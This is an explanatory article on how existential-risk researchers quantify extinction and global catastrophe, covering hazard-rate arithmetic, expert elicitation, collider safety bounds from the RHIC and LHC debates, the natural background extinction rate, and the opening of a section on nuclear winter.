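# How academic researchers model human extinction and mass-casualty catastrophe from advanced technology

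## What is being estimated, and by what methods

Existential risk studies is a small field that examines how humanity could come to an end and how likely that is. Its researchers study natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, and human-made ones, such as nuclear war, engineered pathogens, artificial intelligence and high-energy physics experiments. They draw on safety engineering, epidemiology, climate science, philosophy and the psychology of forecasting, and they have never shared one vocabulary. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Beard and Torres sort its researchers into successive waves that differ in their values, methods and definitions of key terms.

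The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge did much to establish the subject. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American think tank, uses the methods of professional risk analysis. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington, which measures the worldwide burden of disease, approaches the subject from public health. Other organisations outside universities include RAND, a large American policy research organisation that in the 1950s developed a well-known technique for questioning experts, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments.

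### Extinction, existential catastrophe, global catastrophe

Human extinction is the death of every human being. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves points out that this definition, though precise, does not quite capture what researchers worry about. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the concern must be premature extinction. And if successors with the same intelligence and capacity for well-being replaced *Homo sapiens*, the species would be extinct, but on an impartial view no catastrophe would have occurred.

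An existential catastrophe is extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Greaves gives examples in which people survive: a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns; a totalitarian regime uses technology to control the whole world permanently; climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can feed. Someone living shortly after such a regime took over could not know that it would last, and so could not be certain that an existential catastrophe had occurred. Partly for this reason, Greaves leans towards a definition based on expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability.

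A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster short of extinction. Forecasting studies usually define it by the number of deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament defined "catastrophe" as an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would meet that definition. The categories overlap only partly. A permanent world dictatorship that came to power without bloodshed would be an existential catastrophe, but a definition based on deaths would exclude it.

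Published estimates mix these endpoints freely. The fullest survey of them is by Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, which first appeared in 2020 and covers 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Some of the claims concern extinction and some the collapse of civilisation, while others never state how severe the event would have to be. Seth Baum of GCRI wrote a reply, summarised in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, in which he treats the endpoint as a threshold. Each study picks a minimum severity *s* and estimates the probability that some event exceeds it. For a single hazard such as nuclear war that means

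$$P(\text{severity} > s) = P(\text{war}) \times P(\text{severity} > s \mid \text{war}),$$

so the analyst needs to know how likely a war is and also how bad wars of that kind can get. A higher threshold can only lower the answer.

How much lower the estimates are for extinction than for catastrophe depends on who is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports estimates of both from the same participants. Subject experts put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%. Superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, gave 9% and 1%. The experts' estimate was about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and six times theirs for extinction. Comparing the experts' 6% for extinction with the superforecasters' 9% for catastrophe would wrongly suggest that the superforecasters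 were more worried.

### Putting time spans on one footing

Differences in time span do as much damage, but arithmetic can repair part of it. The hazard rate, *h*, is the probability that an event happens in a given year, provided it has not happened before. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through a hundred in a row is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself a hundred times. The probability that the event happens at some point in a century is therefore

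$$1-(1-h)^{100}.$$

A constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year gives about a 9.5% probability of extinction over a century. Adding up the hundred yearly risks would give 10%, which is slightly too high because humanity can go extinct only once. A rate of 1% a year gives 63%, and 0.01% gives just under 1%. The yearly rate *h* that corresponds to a probability *p* over a century is $h = 1-(1-p)^{1/100}$.

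Two estimates in the survey, both based on versions of the same argument, show why converting to annual rates matters. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist, put the chance that humanity fails to survive another 5,100 years at less than 2.5%. Fergus Simpson put the chance that it fails to survive the next century at 20%. These probabilities differ by a factor of eight, but expressed as constant hazard rates they are about 0.0005% and 0.22% a year, which differ by a factor of roughly 450.

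The assumption of a constant annual risk is also questionable. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year in choosing how far to discount the future. If that rate held forever, humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years would be about 1 in 22,000. If an analyst instead thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 0.2% or zero, the average is still 0.1% and the risk over a century barely changes, at 9.1%, but the chance of surviving 10,000 years rises to about one half.

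Risk also depends on how much would be lost. Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the average loss if it happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out this relationship formally for AI. With a world population of 8 billion, a 1% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and a 0.1% chance of extinction both have an expected toll of 8 million deaths. Many researchers would still call extinction far worse, because it also rules out everyone who would have lived later. Whether to count those future lives as a loss, and how heavily, is a question about values that the calculation cannot settle. Greaves notes that some theories of population ethics do not imply that premature extinction would be enormously bad.

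### An event with no track record

Analysts usually estimate a risk from how often the event has happened, as insurers do with house fires. Human extinction has never happened, so there is no frequency to count, and the astronomer Carl Sagan remarked that apocalyptic predictions "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". Humanity's long survival does not by itself show that the risk is low. Observers exist only where extinction has not happened, so they would see an unbroken record of survival even if the danger had been high. Researchers call this kind of bias an observation selection effect.

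Short records can be misleading even for events that would leave survivors. Beard and colleagues imagine asteroids of a certain size that have a 0.004 probability of striking the Earth each year. There is about a 67% chance that a hundred years of observation would include no strike, which would lead a naive analyst to underestimate the risk. Gordon Woo, a risk analyst, proposes counting near misses as well, because asteroids that passed close by provide information about those that might hit.

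Most of the field uses probability in the Bayesian sense, as a degree of belief that researchers should revise by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. The starting belief, or prior, hardly matters in ordinary science because the data soon outweigh it, but data on these catastrophes are so scarce that the prior can determine the estimate. The estimates also depend on an assumption about what people will do. Beard and colleagues generally read them as "business as usual" forecasts, which assume that humanity will keep reducing risk about as much as it does now, and they suspect that this assumption overstates the danger.

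One source of uncertainty in such a calculation is its inputs. An analyst who is unsure of an input, such as how often laboratory workers accidentally infect themselves, can give it a range and carry that range through the calculation. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the same simple model of a pandemic starting in a laboratory as Fouchier, but with different inputs, and their probabilities differed from his by more than seven orders of magnitude. Ranges need to be combined carefully. If three independent inputs each have a 5% chance of exceeding their upper bound, all three will do so together only once in 8,000 cases, so multiplying the upper bounds produces a figure far more extreme than any of them.

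Model error is the chance that the argument or model itself is wrong, and putting ranges on the inputs does not account for it. Anders Sandberg, then at the Oxford institute, encountered this problem when he and his colleagues examined the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. He recalls in *Thinking long-term, vast and slow* that the probability of a mistake in such an analysis is greater than the risk it is meant to bound. A calculated risk of one in a billion offers little assurance if one in ten thousand such calculations is badly wrong. He recommends deriving several independent bounds, though he concedes that this is a hassle.

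### Ten methods and four criteria

Beard, Rowe and Fox grouped the ways of producing an estimate into ten methods and graded each from Very Low to High on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the scarce evidence, and uncertainty is whether its results reflect doubt accurately or hide it. Accessibility is whether a small research group could apply the method, and utility is whether the results help policymakers.

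| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very Low | High |
| Individual opinion | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
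| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted aggregation | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation | High/Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The grades are the authors' own informal judgements, and they flag several as uncertain.

Analytical arguments use almost no evidence about particular dangers. The best known is the doomsday argument, on which Gott and Simpson based their figures. If a person's place in the sequence of all humans who will ever live is like a random draw, that person is unlikely to be among the first 5%, so the total number of humans is unlikely to exceed twenty times the number born so far. Beard and colleagues consider this a poor estimate but accept that it might supply a prior.

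Toy models start from history. If similar but smaller events have happened before, the analyst can fit a distribution to them and use it to estimate the probability of a huge one. A common choice is a power law, under which very large events are rare but far more likely than under a bell curve. If the event has no precedent, the analyst can split it into steps that do and multiply their probabilities, each conditional on the step before. This is called a conjunctive model. Martin Hellman estimated the chance of nuclear war this way, using four steps leading out of a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. The main weakness of toy models is that they assume the present resembles the past. Laboratories have become safer, for example, which lowers one risk, but air travel and megacities raise the risk of a pandemic.

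A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Engineers in the nuclear industry developed the method for failures such as damage to a reactor core, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). The analyst puts the failure at the top and lists what could cause it, then what could cause each cause, joining causes with AND where all are necessary and OR where any one is enough. If two independent causes have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, an AND gate gives 0.02 and an OR gate gives 0.28. Real causes are seldom independent, since one power cut can disable both the alarm and the backup. A Bayesian network can represent this dependence, but someone has to supply each node's probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that feed into it.

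When the review came out, nobody had applied Bayesian networks directly to extinction. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using them for a less severe danger from AI. Where historical data are scarce, the method would use expert opinions combined into a single probability distribution.

Large scientific models of influenza or the climate, adapted to extreme cases, score highest on every criterion except accessibility. Few people can modify these models without breaking them. Their builders seldom designed them to study catastrophes, so critics can dismiss extreme results as malfunctions.

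### Asking people

About 45% of the sources in the review relied at least partly on opinion, with no direct reference to a model, data or analytical argument, including every source on artificial intelligence. Stern's 0.1% is in the same category. Opinion can still be useful, and a few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, but Beard and colleagues found that few of those who had published such figures reported any training. Opinion is also subject to known biases. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that an expert may give too much weight to a recent, widely reported failure and overestimate its likelihood relative to less dramatic, more common ones.

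In 2013, Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel published a comparison of methods for estimating the probability of human extinction, looking for more disciplined ways to make the judgement. In the simplest method, plain elicitation, an assessor considers everything together and names a probability. In their "whole evidence Bayesian" approach, the assessor judges the likelihood and danger of each threat separately. In evidential reasoning, the assessor judges how much each piece of evidence supports each outcome, and the support can total less than 100%. Human adaptability, for example, might lend 30% support to surviving the next thousand years and 10% to not surviving, with the remaining 60% left uncommitted. In a scenario-based method, the assessor imagines a sequence of events leading to extinction, estimates what share of possible futures it represents, and repeats the exercise until no plausible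 sequences remain. Tonn and Stiefel also considered Bayesian networks and some computationally intensive techniques, including modelling very large numbers of possible worlds.

Some researchers recommended combining the methods and having a panel of experts reach an overall judgement from all the results. Beard and colleagues disagree because they think a panel would blend distinct perspectives into one and add its own biases. They also report that nobody had yet properly applied the more explicit ways of reasoning to extinction.

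Pooling many opinions can cancel individual errors if people judge independently, but this is hard to arrange in a field where researchers attend the same conferences. Multiplying pooled probabilities can also misrepresent the experts' overall views. Suppose three experts estimate the probability of superintelligent AI and the probability of extinction if it arrives. The first answers 90% and 10%, the second 10% and 90%, and the third 50% and 50%. The median answer to each question is 50%, and multiplying the medians gives 25%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 9%, 9% and 25%, with a median of 9%.

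Expert elicitation in the strict sense is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. Roger Cooke's version gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers, but no test question resembles extinction closely enough to show who is good at judging it. Superforecasters face a similar objection, because their advantage shrinks markedly on questions more than twelve months ahead. In RAND's Delphi technique, a panel answers, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary with reasons, and the members revise their answers over further rounds. Prediction markets, where people trade on outcomes, are poorly suited to extinction because nobody would survive to collect on a correct bet.

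Careful questioning can help experts estimate risks they at first dismiss. In an unpublished study, David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease how likely it was that a natural disease would kill a billion people, and they disputed that it could happen at all. He then asked for a fundamental reason why it could not, and had them work out what properties such a disease would need. After that they gave usable answers with a fair degree of agreement, though none wanted to be quoted. One still thought the event impossible, but could now give a reason, which was that public health authorities would always respond in time.

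Baum saw a pattern across the grades: the methods that produce good results are hard to use. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted this trade-off but replied that researchers could easily do better on both counts, for example by setting out their reasoning and stating how confident they are. Their original review complained more sharply that poorly made estimates stay in circulation when better ones are available. Baum doubts that quantifying a risk is always worth the effort. He argues that a measure that reduces a risk and has no drawback is worth taking whatever the probability, and that decision-makers often learn more from the analysis behind a figure than from the figure itself.

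## Particle colliders and what past survival can prove

The atomic bomb was the first technology that scientists seriously suspected could end life on Earth. In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, considered whether a nuclear explosion could start a chain reaction that would burn up the atmosphere or the oceans. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller analysed the possible reactions and concluded that it was unreasonable to expect such a reaction to spread. They did not estimate a probability, and they recommended more work because their argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

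The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, had been ready to cancel the tests if the chance of global catastrophe exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent found no basis for such a number in the Los Alamos analysis. He asked Hans Bethe, who had played a key role in the original work, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large.

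### Gold nuclei at Brookhaven

The question returned in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. In a letter published in *Scientific American*, a reader asked whether the collider might make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but he also raised and dismissed another possibility, a hypothetical particle called a strangelet. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), by Eric Johnson, recounts that Wilczek's reply prompted more questions in the press, and that the laboratory's director asked him and three other physicists for a safety report. They finished by the end of September, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), and saw no reason to delay the machine.

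The published version of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, examined three ways in which a collision might destroy the Earth. It might create a black hole that swallowed the planet. It might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Or it might produce a strangelet, a lump of matter containing many strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb one nucleus after another until it had converted the whole planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

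The panel's theoretical argument was that strangelets could cause a catastrophe only if four unlikely conditions all held. Strange matter had to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it had to last long enough to do harm, their preferred charge had to be negative, and a heavy-ion collision had to be able to make one. The last condition looked especially doubtful, because strangelets are cold and dense and the collisions are extremely hot. Under one standard model of how particles clump together, the probability that RHIC would make a typical dangerous strangelet in its lifetime was about $2\times10^{-35}$, even if such strangelets could exist.

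### The cosmic-ray argument

Physicists also had evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays are nuclei that travel through space at nearly the speed of light, and they have been hitting one another and other matter for billions of years. If collisions like RHIC's could destroy a world, natural collisions should already have done so where astronomers could see the result.

The Moon is a convenient target because it has no atmosphere to protect it and its soil contains iron. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron nuclei on the lunar surface about $10^{28}$ times. Suppose each collision had a probability *p* of making a dangerous strangelet. The expected number made on the Moon would be $10^{28}p$, and since the Moon is still made of rock, that number was probably not much above one. So *p* is at most about $10^{-28}$. RHIC would produce some $2\times10^{11}$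 collisions in ten years, which gives a risk over its lifetime of no more than

$$2\times10^{11}\times10^{-28}=2\times10^{-17}.$$

This simple version is too optimistic. In a collider two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. On the Moon a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, so a strangelet would keep moving and probably break up against other nuclei before it could stop. Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this by weakening the bound by a factor of a million, to $2\times10^{-11}$, or 1 in 50 billion. Most of those lunar collisions also had less energy than RHIC's. Counting only the ones that match RHIC's energy raises the bound to 1 in 100,000, and also requiring gold cosmic rays instead of iron raises it to 1, which excludes nothing. The panel preferred the strongest of these bounds, because theory suggests that lower energies are better for making strangelets and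 that iron is nearly as good as gold.

At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, took the problem of fast debris more seriously by assuming the worst case, in which strangelets form only at the centre of a collision, so that none made on the Moon would survive. They therefore considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift in the interstellar gas until it collapsed into stars. The gas that forms a star like the Sun would contain about $10^{16}p$ of them. One would be enough to convert the star, releasing more energy than a supernova. A typical galaxy has only about five supernovae in a thousand years, and Dar and colleagues reasoned that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had raised that rate by 50%. On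 this reasoning, *p* must be below $10^{-19}$, which limits the risk from ten years of RHIC to 1 in 50 million.

This argument also has a gap, because it doesn't cover strangelets that last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but much less than a million years. One made in the laboratory could stop in the wall and start growing, while its counterparts in space would decay long before a star formed. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several such gaps, some of them new, though none affected the theoretical case. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that no observational bound was entirely satisfactory under worst-case assumptions, but pointed out that a gap in a bound does not make a strangelet any more likely.

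### A hundred and twenty expected deaths

Kent objected mainly to how people described the bounds. Dar and colleagues had called theirs "safe and stringent", and the first version of the Brookhaven report described a bound of roughly 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent multiplied the probabilities by the world's population, then about 6 billion. The table applies his method to the revised figures.

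| Source | Evidence and assumption | Upper bound on risk, ten years of RHIC | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues | Moon, iron at lower energies | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues | Supernovae, heavy nuclei at RHIC energies | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Jaffe and colleagues | Moon, gold striking iron at lower energies | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Jaffe and colleagues | Moon, iron at RHIC energies | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

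No government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public. Standard risk analysis treats a small chance of a vast loss as at least as bad as its expected value, so a risk equal to the CERN bound ought to be just as unacceptable. Kent also compared the bounds with British rules for radioactive waste, which require operators to keep reducing a risk until it is below one in a million a year, typically for accidents that would kill fewer than ten people. Scaled up to the world's population, the same standard would allow an extinction risk of about $10^{-15}$ a year. Counting future generations, on his rough guess of $10^{17}$ lives while the Earth remains habitable, would lower the limit to $10^{-22}$ a year.

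Álvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN panel, told *New Scientist* that it was absurd to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent himself makes the better reply that the supernova calculation puts an upper limit of 1 in 50 million on the risk but does not estimate it. If current theory is right, the risk is exactly zero. The expected deaths matter if the bound is the only reassurance on offer, as its defenders had first presented it. After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven panel withdrew its comments on safety margins and rested its case on theory. As far as Kent knew, the laboratory did not seek new authorisation based on the revised argument.

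Others told Kent that he was ignoring the benefits of research, or that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than natural risks such as a large asteroid impact. Kent put the risk of such an impact at around one in a billion a year. He accepted that benefits might justify a risk but denied that they could make it negligible. He also saw no reason why an unavoidable danger should excuse adding an avoidable one.

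In a note added in 2015, he found another weakness in the Moon bounds. They come from setting the expected number of lunar strangelets at one, which would still have left the Moon a 37% chance of surviving. Excluding a risk with 95% confidence requires an expected number of three, so each bound becomes three times weaker.

### Survivors looking back

Observation selection causes a different problem. The usual argument against a collapse of empty space, which Hut and Rees published in 1983, was that about $10^{47}$ comparable cosmic-ray collisions had already occurred in the part of the universe that could have affected the Earth. That gave a bound of $2\times10^{-36}$ for iron nuclei. But Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that even if such a collapse sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, the few surviving observers would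 still see an unbroken past.

Their remedy was to use evidence that could have come out differently. The other planets and many very old stars have also survived, and in most scenarios their destruction would not have prevented anyone from existing to notice it. A collapse of space spreading at the speed of light is an exception, because it would arrive with no warning. For that case they used the Earth's age. If regions of space are destroyed at random, on average once every $\tau$ years, fewer regions remain intact as time passes, so most observers should live on planets that formed early. The distribution of formation times $t$ that observers see is

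$$f^*(t)\propto f(t)\,e^{-t/\tau},$$

where $f(t)$ is the rate at which habitable planets form. The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late enough to exclude any $\tau$ below 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence. Natural collisions outnumber those in accelerators by at least a thousand to one, on Tegmark and Bostrom's reading of the Brookhaven report, so they put the accelerator risk below $10^{-12}$ a year.

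Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, called the exponential factor a fundamental error because it assumes that a catastrophe can prevent a planet from forming as effectively as it can destroy one afterwards. An asteroid cannot hit a planet that does not yet exist, and a strangelet that passed by before the planet formed would probably be long gone. If destruction can begin only once a planet has formed, early and late planets have the same chance of surviving any given period, so we can't infer the danger from when the Earth formed. Kent also objected to the factor of a thousand, which falls to ten on the Brookhaven panel's most cautious assumptions. His first criticism applies least to the collapse of space, the one scenario for which Tegmark and Bostrom needed the Earth's age, because a collapse would destroy a region whether or not it contained planets.

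### When the argument may be wrong

These disputes had exposed mistakes in arguments that experts had considered settled. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) showed how to include the chance of such mistakes in a risk estimate.

Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen either with *A* true or with *A* false, so its total probability is the sum of the two cases:

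$$P(X)=P(X\text{ and }A)+P(X\text{ and not }A).$$

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Substituting this into each term gives

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

A safety report supplies only $P(X\mid A)$. Suppose it gives one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw in the argument is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is also one in a thousand. Then

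$$P(X)=10^{-9}\times0.999+10^{-3}\times10^{-3}\approx1.001\times10^{-6}.$$

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Even if better physics lowered the report's figure to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change. The same applies to the probability of less than $10^{-40}$ that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned in a talk about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have never published odds for that scenario.

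A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The supernova argument took about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

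They divide the possible failures into theory, model and calculation:

$$P(A)=P(\text{theory})\times P(\text{model}\mid\text{theory})\times P(\text{calculation}).$$

Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory was missing radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers understood the physics, but their model left out an important reaction, and the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Theory has also changed in collider safety. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* notes that later work in string theory undermined Wilczek's reasons for dismissing black holes.

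The hardest term to estimate is $P(X\mid\text{not }A)$, the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Lowering it in the example from one in a thousand to one in a million brings the total down to about two in a billion, close to the original report's figure. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what value to use, so they ask instead what value would make the LHC acceptable. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They consider that too bold to assume without an argument, and conclude that CERN's safety report should not be the last word. A physicist could answer that a flawed proof of safety is not evidence of danger, and that most imaginable mechanisms for destroying the planet do not exist. That is a reasonable ground for choosing a low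 value, but it is a judgement about physics and cannot be derived from the formula.

Ord and colleagues also considered several objections to the formula. One is that extra uncertainty might lower the risk as easily as raise it. This is true of middling probabilities, but almost any alternative to an estimate of one in a billion is higher. Another objection is that the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since any proof that it is safe could be wrong. They reply that with no plausible mechanism either way, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. Even if their own paper has a 90% chance of being wrong, the estimate in the example still rises from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

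Deriving several independent bounds, as Sandberg recommends, can sharply reduce model error. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, both will be flawed only once in a million cases. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 paper on the LHC by Giddings and Mangano for arguing this way. Several physical theories predict that any tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once. If those theories are wrong, a stable black hole would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged ones that stopped inside the Earth. If stable black holes are neutral, those made by cosmic rays could pass through the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them. Any kind that could consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed those stars long ago, yet astronomers still observe them. With any other kind, the Earth would last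 out its natural lifetime.

The theoretical and observational arguments are not fully independent, though. In discussing RHIC, Kent had warned that the observational bounds also rest on theoretical assumptions, so an error in the theory could weaken both arguments at once.

### The natural background rate

Humanity's past survival can also put an upper limit on the combined risk from many dangers. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used it to estimate the highest plausible rate of extinction from all natural causes, including unidentified ones. They did not need to list asteroids, volcanoes and diseases separately, because *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and a high rate of extinction would make such a long history improbable.

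With a constant extinction rate of $\mu$ a year, the probability of surviving for *t* years is $e^{-\mu t}$. This is also the likelihood of the rate, meaning how probable the observed survival would be if the rate were true. Setting it to one in a million for 200,000 years gives

$$\mu=\frac{\ln(1{,}000{,}000)}{200{,}000}\approx6.9\times10^{-5},$$

or roughly 1 in 14,000 a year. If the natural rate were any higher, fewer than one species in a million would last as long as humans have. A looser standard of one in ten gives 1 in 87,000 a year. Longer histories lower both bounds.

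| Start of the record | Years survived | Bound at a likelihood of one in ten | Bound at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The paper describes the 1 in 14,000 figure as nearly certain and expresses modest confidence in the 1 in 87,000 figure. Over a century, these are risks of about 0.7% and 0.1%. A likelihood of one in ten does not mean a 90% probability that the true rate is lower, because calculating that probability requires a prior.

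The obvious objection is again selection bias. If species take a long time to develop science, then every species able to date its own fossils will have a long history, however dangerous its past was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this by adding a random step to the model, at which a species becomes able to study its own past. They counted only the species that reached this step before dying out.

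When that step can come at any time with a constant probability, the bounds change little. Even if it would normally take billions of years, the 1 in 14,000 bound rises only to about 1 in 12,000, and the 1 in 87,000 bound stays within a factor of two. This is because the survivors in a dangerous world are mostly those that developed science early. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years and science after a million, the few species that achieved science would do so after about 1,000 years on average, so a history of 200,000 years would still be surprising.

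They obtained similar results when the step became more likely over time or required several stages, unless they chose settings that made early science almost impossible. The bound fails if science always takes a fixed time $\tau$ to develop. The likelihood is then $e^{-\mu(t-\tau)}$, and with $\tau$ at 195,000 years only the last 5,000 years of survival count as evidence. They reject this model as overconfident. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be 1 in 200 million by their figure (the formula gives nearer 1 in 500 million), and they see no reason to think an early start to science is less likely than that. They also cite archaeological evidence that signs of modern behaviour such as artwork appeared in parts of Africa up to 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

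Other species provide a check that is less exposed to selection bias, since their extinction would not have stopped humans from evolving. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the highest cited estimate for mammals is below two extinctions per million species-years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Large volcanic eruptions are the hardest hazard to reconcile with a low extinction rate, because one estimate has them occurring every 17,000 years. But humans survived the largest eruption of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it.

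This reasoning applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. It may not apply to natural disease, because modern travel could make a disease far more dangerous than it was to scattered bands of hunters. But the bound is still useful for judging claims about that risk. Anyone who claims that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also believe that modern conditions have multiplied the old risk at least 14 times, or at least 870 times if the tightest bound is right.

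Humanity's long survival record is irrelevant to the risk from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or artificial intelligence, because these dangers were absent for nearly all of it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues believe that human-made risks exceed natural ones, but acknowledge that this rests on speculation. Their formula shows that recent survival can establish little. Over the roughly eighty years since the first atomic bombs, the one-in-ten standard excludes only extinction rates above about 3% a year. At that rate, humanity would have about a 6% chance of surviving a century.

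## Nuclear war, soot and famine

Researchers estimate the toll of a large nuclear war by linking separate models in a chain, because the only nuclear attacks in history were the two single bombs dropped on Japan in 1945. In the models, warheads strike targets and start fires, which produce soot. Some of the soot rises into the stratosphere, the stable layer of air above the weather, where it blocks sunlight. The surface cools, crops fail, countries stop exporting food and people starve. Each model uses the output of the one before, so an error in the estimated amount of soot carries through to the estimates of temperatures, harvests and deaths.

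The height of the smoke matters because rain usually clears particles from the lower atmosphere within about a week. The stratosphere has no rain, so particles there can stay up for years. Researchers measure the soot in teragrams (Tg), each equal to a million tonnes.

### The 1983 paper and its critics

The atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to smoke in 1982, when they calculated how much forest fires would reduce sunlight after a nuclear war. A year later Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan added burning cities, and the idea became known as nuclear winter. In their main scenario, as summarized in the National Academies' review of the field, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), weapons with a total yield of 5,000 megatons produced about 225 Tg of smoke, roughly half of it from cities and suburbs and a third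 from wildfires. Temperatures in the interiors of the northern continents fell by as much as 35 °C, to about −23 °C.

The dimming depends on a quantity called optical depth, written $\tau$. If smoke only absorbs light, the fraction of sunlight that passes straight down through it is

$$e^{-\tau}.$$

Smoke with an optical depth of 0.5 lets through 61% of the light, and smoke with an optical depth of 5 lets through 0.7%. The 1983 calculations gave optical depths from about 0.5 to 20, lasting three or four weeks. The effect levels off as smoke thickens, because smoke that already blocks 99% of the light can't block much more.

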